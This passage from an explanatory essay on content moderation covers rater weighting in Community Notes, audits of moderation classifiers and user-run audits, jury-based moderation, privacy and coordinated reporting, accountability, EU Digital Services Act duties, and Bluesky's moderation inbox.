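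The same researchers propose judging raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their leniency and position. The software predicts each rating, squares the error and averages the squares for each rater. It then weights each rater by one divided by that average.

Suppose two raters of average leniency rate the same five notes, with 1 for "Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". One, a dissenter, belongs to the smaller camp and rates in line with its views. The other, a careless rater, has no particular position and clicks at random.

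| Final status of the note | Dissenter: predicted, actual | Careless rater: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 1 |
| Helpful | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 0 |
| Helpful | 0.2, 0 | 0.6, 1 |
| Helpful | 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 0 |
| Not Helpful | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Agreement with final status** | 2 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| **Average squared error** | 0.034 | 0.266 |
| **Weight** | 29 | 4 |

Ranking raters by agreement puts the careless rater first. Scoring them by consistency gives the dissenter nearly eight times as much weight, even though the dissenter rejected three notes that X displayed.

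However, neither score reveals a judge who is consistent but careless. Someone who clicks "Helpful" on all five notes without reading them agrees with the final status four times. Once the software has estimated this person's leniency, their average squared error is only about 0.05, so they get a weight of about 18. An operator could detect such judges by mixing in a few posts with obvious answers, some that break the rule and some that don't.

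On Community Notes data from July 2023 to June 2024, the new weights reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. Better predictions of ratings may or may not mean better verdicts. The researchers also proved that these weights give the most precise estimates of note quality, but only if raters already report their honest views. They didn't test whether the new score would make raters more honest.

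### Checking the model and its verdicts

An operator can check the model by comparing its predictions with a real panel's verdicts on new posts, separately for each group, as described earlier. Gordon and colleagues add that the people a model represents should take part in auditing it. For instance, jurors could review a sample of the verdicts predicted in their name and correct any mistakes.

Outcome audits start from the posts. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on the 300 posts containing reclaimed slurs that Chance's earlier team had collected. Agreement with the majority of community raters (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the n-word. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of the posts. Only two models did better, and only when given definitions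 of reclaimed and derogatory use.

WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so it was a poor fit for the task. None of the eight models is recent, and community raters disagreed so much with each other that no system could match them closely. Even so, a platform that used WildGuard to moderate such posts would silence the people it meant to protect.

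The audit also shows why operators should count both wrongly flagged and wrongly allowed posts. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average estimate that a post broke the rules fell for derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones, by 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. An audit that counted only wrongly flagged posts would have missed the added leniency towards derogatory uses.

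The digital rights group EFF reports that, according to documents leaked from Meta, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, while the company often missed hate speech that broke its own rules. EFF recommends regular audits, with special attention to less widely used languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones.

Such audits need more data than operators might expect. An auditor needs nearly 700 harmless posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a classifier wrongly removes 15% of one group's harmless posts and 10% of another's. Platforms often don't know which group an author belongs to, so the auditor may have to collect posts from communities that identify themselves.

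### Audits that users run

Experts test for the problems they think of. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping software tended to focus on white faces and on women, although Twitter had apparently tested it for racial and gender bias and found none. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that some audits of this kind have led companies to change or drop an algorithm.

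Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel that lets people without technical training audit Perspective. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The sample covers the full range of toxicity, with extra comments near the cutoff.
2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a personal model, which uses other raters' labels to predict how this user would rate thousands more comments.
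3. The user picks a topic or types in a list of words, and a chart shows where Perspective departs from the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the comments behind the chart, selects examples and writes a report for the developer.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The 17 people who tried the tool found problems that experts had already reported, along with some that had received less attention, such as veiled hate that Perspective missed and reclaimed slurs that it flagged. Some of them objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether.

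The fourth step is essential because the chart compares Perspective with a prediction of the user's answers. Suppose the user disagrees with Perspective on 100 comments out of 1,000, and the personal model gets 20% of the user's yes-or-no answers wrong. The chart will show 80 of the real disagreements and 180 false ones. A user who reported the totals without reading the comments would mostly be reporting the personal model's mistakes.

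Lam, Pan and colleagues write in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that IndieLabel later became available to the public and that its reports go to a database of AI flaws. Perspective is about to close, but the method could work with its successors, provided someone supplies a set of comments with individual raters' labels.

Newer projects give communities more of the work. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes audit tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawai'i, because existing tools mostly serve individual users rather than the communities that experience particular harms. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects a community's ordinary conversations with language models, along with people's accounts of what they were trying to do and whether it worked. This could reveal failures a fixed set of test comments would miss.

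A company can ignore any of these reports. Outsiders can audit it without its permission, but Lam told Stanford HAI that they then depend on public pressure to get anything changed. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), who examined how software that removes sexual images treats queer people, asked for a way to report wrong flags and get a timely answer. That requires the platform to commit in advance to replying.

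### Publishing the jury

Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist whose posts a classifier has removed, and who wonders whether the people behind it had different politics. With an ordinary classifier, the activist cannot find out. The researchers want any organisation that uses jury learning to publish its jury's composition and offer a sandbox where anyone can try a different jury and see which verdicts change.

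The jury's composition alone doesn't show how the operator chose it. Saanvi, the invented founder, tried several juries and kept the one she liked. Her site should therefore also publish the juries she rejected, the cutoff for a toxic verdict, and how many of the 100 simulated juries dissented.

People who object to a jury's composition could bring something like a Batson challenge. In an American court, the side accused of excluding jurors unfairly must give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it. A platform could easily copy this exchange, but the procedure is worth very little if the operator who picked the jury also rules on the challenge. A community vote or an outside panel could rule instead.

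### Privacy, consent and pressure

A sandbox can reveal individual raters' opinions. Suppose it lets visitors name the twelve jurors on a jury. A visitor replaces one juror with another, and the jury's average score for a comment rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The total has risen by 1.2, so the visitor knows that the new juror's predicted score is 1.2 points higher than the old one's. With enough comments, the visitor could build a profile of the new juror's opinions. A public version should let visitors choose only broad groups of jurors, and should round its results.

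Jury learning needs sensitive facts about raters, such as their sexual orientation, and Gordon's team warn that an attacker might recover them by matching the data with other records. They suggest drawing on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise distorts results most for small groups, which are often the groups an auditor most needs to check.

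Someone paid to label comments for an hour may not expect software to keep giving verdicts in their name for years, so operators should explain this before asking for consent and let raters withdraw later. The trained model still holds a representation of a rater after their labels are deleted, so the operator has to remove that too and retrain.

Real jurors also face pressure from people who lose. Weibo published its jurors' votes and reasons, which helps users check the system but could help them take revenge. A platform can reasonably name paid experts, who accept a public role, while keeping ordinary jurors anonymous. Publishing votes by group doesn't always keep jurors anonymous. If a panel has only one Muslim member, "the Muslim juror voted to remove" identifies that person to anyone who knows the panel.

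A user's choice of judges can also reveal something about the user, as when someone subscribes to a labeler for trans users. On Bluesky these choices aren't public, but its documentation says that the servers handling a user's requests can determine which labelers the user follows.

### Coordinated raters and terms of office

An organised group can try to take over a jury. If jurors choose their own cases, four friends can control a jury of seven. If the platform assigns cases at random, a group that makes up 10% of the pool will hold a majority on about 0.3% of juries, and one that makes up 30% will do so on about 13%. Random assignment therefore works well until the group is large, and a group can grow quickly if anyone can volunteer. Scoring raters by consistency wouldn't help, because people who vote as instructed are very consistent. An operator would do better to look for accounts that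 joined at around the same time and vote alike even on close cases.

Groups can also manipulate which posts reach the judges. Bluesky received nearly 10 million reports in 2025, and 72.9% of reported accounts had more than one report against them. It prohibits coordinated reporting that aims to silence permitted speech. Bluesky says that repeated reports about the same post don't speed up its review, which removes one reason to organise them. Weibo, by contrast, was more likely to send a post to a jury if more people had reported it.

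There is little direct evidence on how long judges should serve, and findings from the Chinese platforms support both longer and shorter terms. Taobao's jurors became less biased with experience, whereas Weibo's put less effort into their reasons over time. Staggered terms are a reasonable compromise. If a panel of twelve replaces four members every four months, each member serves for a year and at least eight always have some experience. A lottery can fill the empty seats under the original quotas. Modelled jurors need terms as well, since their recorded opinions can go out of date.

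An operator should be able to remove a juror for lying about their identity, colluding or repeatedly misjudging posts with obvious answers, but not for disagreeing with the others. Someone other than the operator should hear the juror's side. The operator should also publish how many jurors it removes from each group, because a rule that seems neutral may mostly remove dissenters.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict

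A person whose post disappears needs someone to complain to, and when users choose the classifier's judges, several parties could be responsible. It makes sense to hold each party responsible for the parts they control.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A juror voted without reading the post | The juror, and whoever supervises the panel |
| The software mispredicted the jury | The service that runs the model |
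| The jury left out people with relevant knowledge | Whoever composed the jury |
| The judges correctly applied a bad rule | Whoever wrote the rule |
| A doubtful verdict removed the post for everyone | The platform that chose removal over a warning |

Users of a private filter bear some responsibility for their choice of judges, at least for what they themselves miss. But they can't consent on behalf of someone whom a labeler has wrongly tagged as a spammer, so the labeler should answer to that person. Jurors who make an honest mistake shouldn't face penalties, or few people would serve.

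For shared removal, the person who wrote the post shouldn't have to work out which row of the table applies. The platform can answer to them for every row and then take up the matter with its suppliers. EFF similarly recommends that platforms regularly audit their outside vendors. The choice of vendor matters because Chance and Chang found that two of the moderation models, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, mishandled reclaimed slurs in ways that couldn't be corrected by changing the prompt. A platform that buys such a model can't fix a known fault without replacing or retraining the model.

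Gordon and colleagues, who invented the jury approach, warn that a company could use it to avoid taking a position on policy and then blame the jurors for the results. They insist that the organisation using a classifier remains accountable for its decisions.

There are good reasons to take the worry seriously. Zhao and Hu suspected that Weibo used its juries partly to win public endorsement for unpopular decisions. Fulay's experiment showed that seeing a selective display of other participants' views can raise people's trust in a decision. Companies also have a motive. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society, and found significant mismatches between corporate incentives and the public interest.

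A company that hands over a decision isn't always dodging responsibility. If a community fixes the quotas, a lottery picks the jurors and the company has to obey them, the company has given up power as well as blame. It sheds only the blame if it keeps control of the jury's composition, the question, the cutoff and the choice of cases, then tells users that the jury decided. A software jury is especially convenient for this because modelled jurors can't publicly object to how the company uses them.

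### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts the main duties on the company that provides the service, whoever its judges are. A company that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms must give the author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the post broke, and whether the company used automated tools.

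"Eight of twelve jurors found this toxic" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't connect the post to a rule. A jury that applies a written standard and marks the offending words, like the panel in the sample instruction sheet, gives the platform much more to explain its verdict with.

The author can then complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. So can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and software can't decide them alone, so a jury of modelled jurors couldn't decide appeals against its own verdicts. A jury of real users could help, under staff supervision.

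If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to accept the result, and users can still go to court. The Act also requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of reports from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. This gives some protection against organised reporting.

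Small companies are exempt from the duties on complaints and dispute bodies, but not from the duty to give reasons. The Act doesn't specify how these duties apply to an independent labeler whose tags take effect only when users subscribe. Compliance is incomplete even among ordinary platforms. Singh and colleagues cite studies that found gaps in the public database to which platforms must send their statements of reasons.

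### Bluesky's moderation inbox

Until late 2026, many Bluesky users never heard about decisions that affected them. In *Introducing the moderation inbox*, Rodericks (2026) explains that the company emailed users only about the most serious decisions, mainly takedowns, and had no way to contact people whose accounts were on independent servers. When it labelled a post as adult content, it usually sent no message.

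On October 30, 2026, Bluesky began testing an in-app inbox that lists a user's reports, whether Bluesky acted on them, and any action against the user's own posts or account. Users can appeal most decisions there, but they still have to use the login screen to appeal suspensions. According to Bluesky's transparency report, humans review all appeals. Bluesky's *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025) explains that if an appeal succeeds, the company reverses the action and restores the account's standing.

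The inbox also shows whether an account has strikes against it and risks a permanent ban. Bluesky promised in 2025 to tell users how close they were to the next penalty, but *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the inbox doesn't show how many strikes lead to a permanent ban. Engadget's *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* reports that users have to turn on beta features to get the inbox, and that it starts empty even for people who already have strikes. The article also mentions earlier complaints that Bluesky's spam filter had repeatedly shut down the accounts of Palestinians raising money for supplies. Clearer notices would have helped them appeal, but wouldn't have stopped the filter from making the same mistake again.

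The 2025 announcement listed what Bluesky's notices would contain: the policy, the severity of the violation, the number of violations, the distance to the next penalty and the length of any suspension. The list didn't include who or what made the judgement. The inbox also covers only Bluesky's own decisions, so a user who thinks a community labeler has wronged them still depends on that labeler's willingness to listen.
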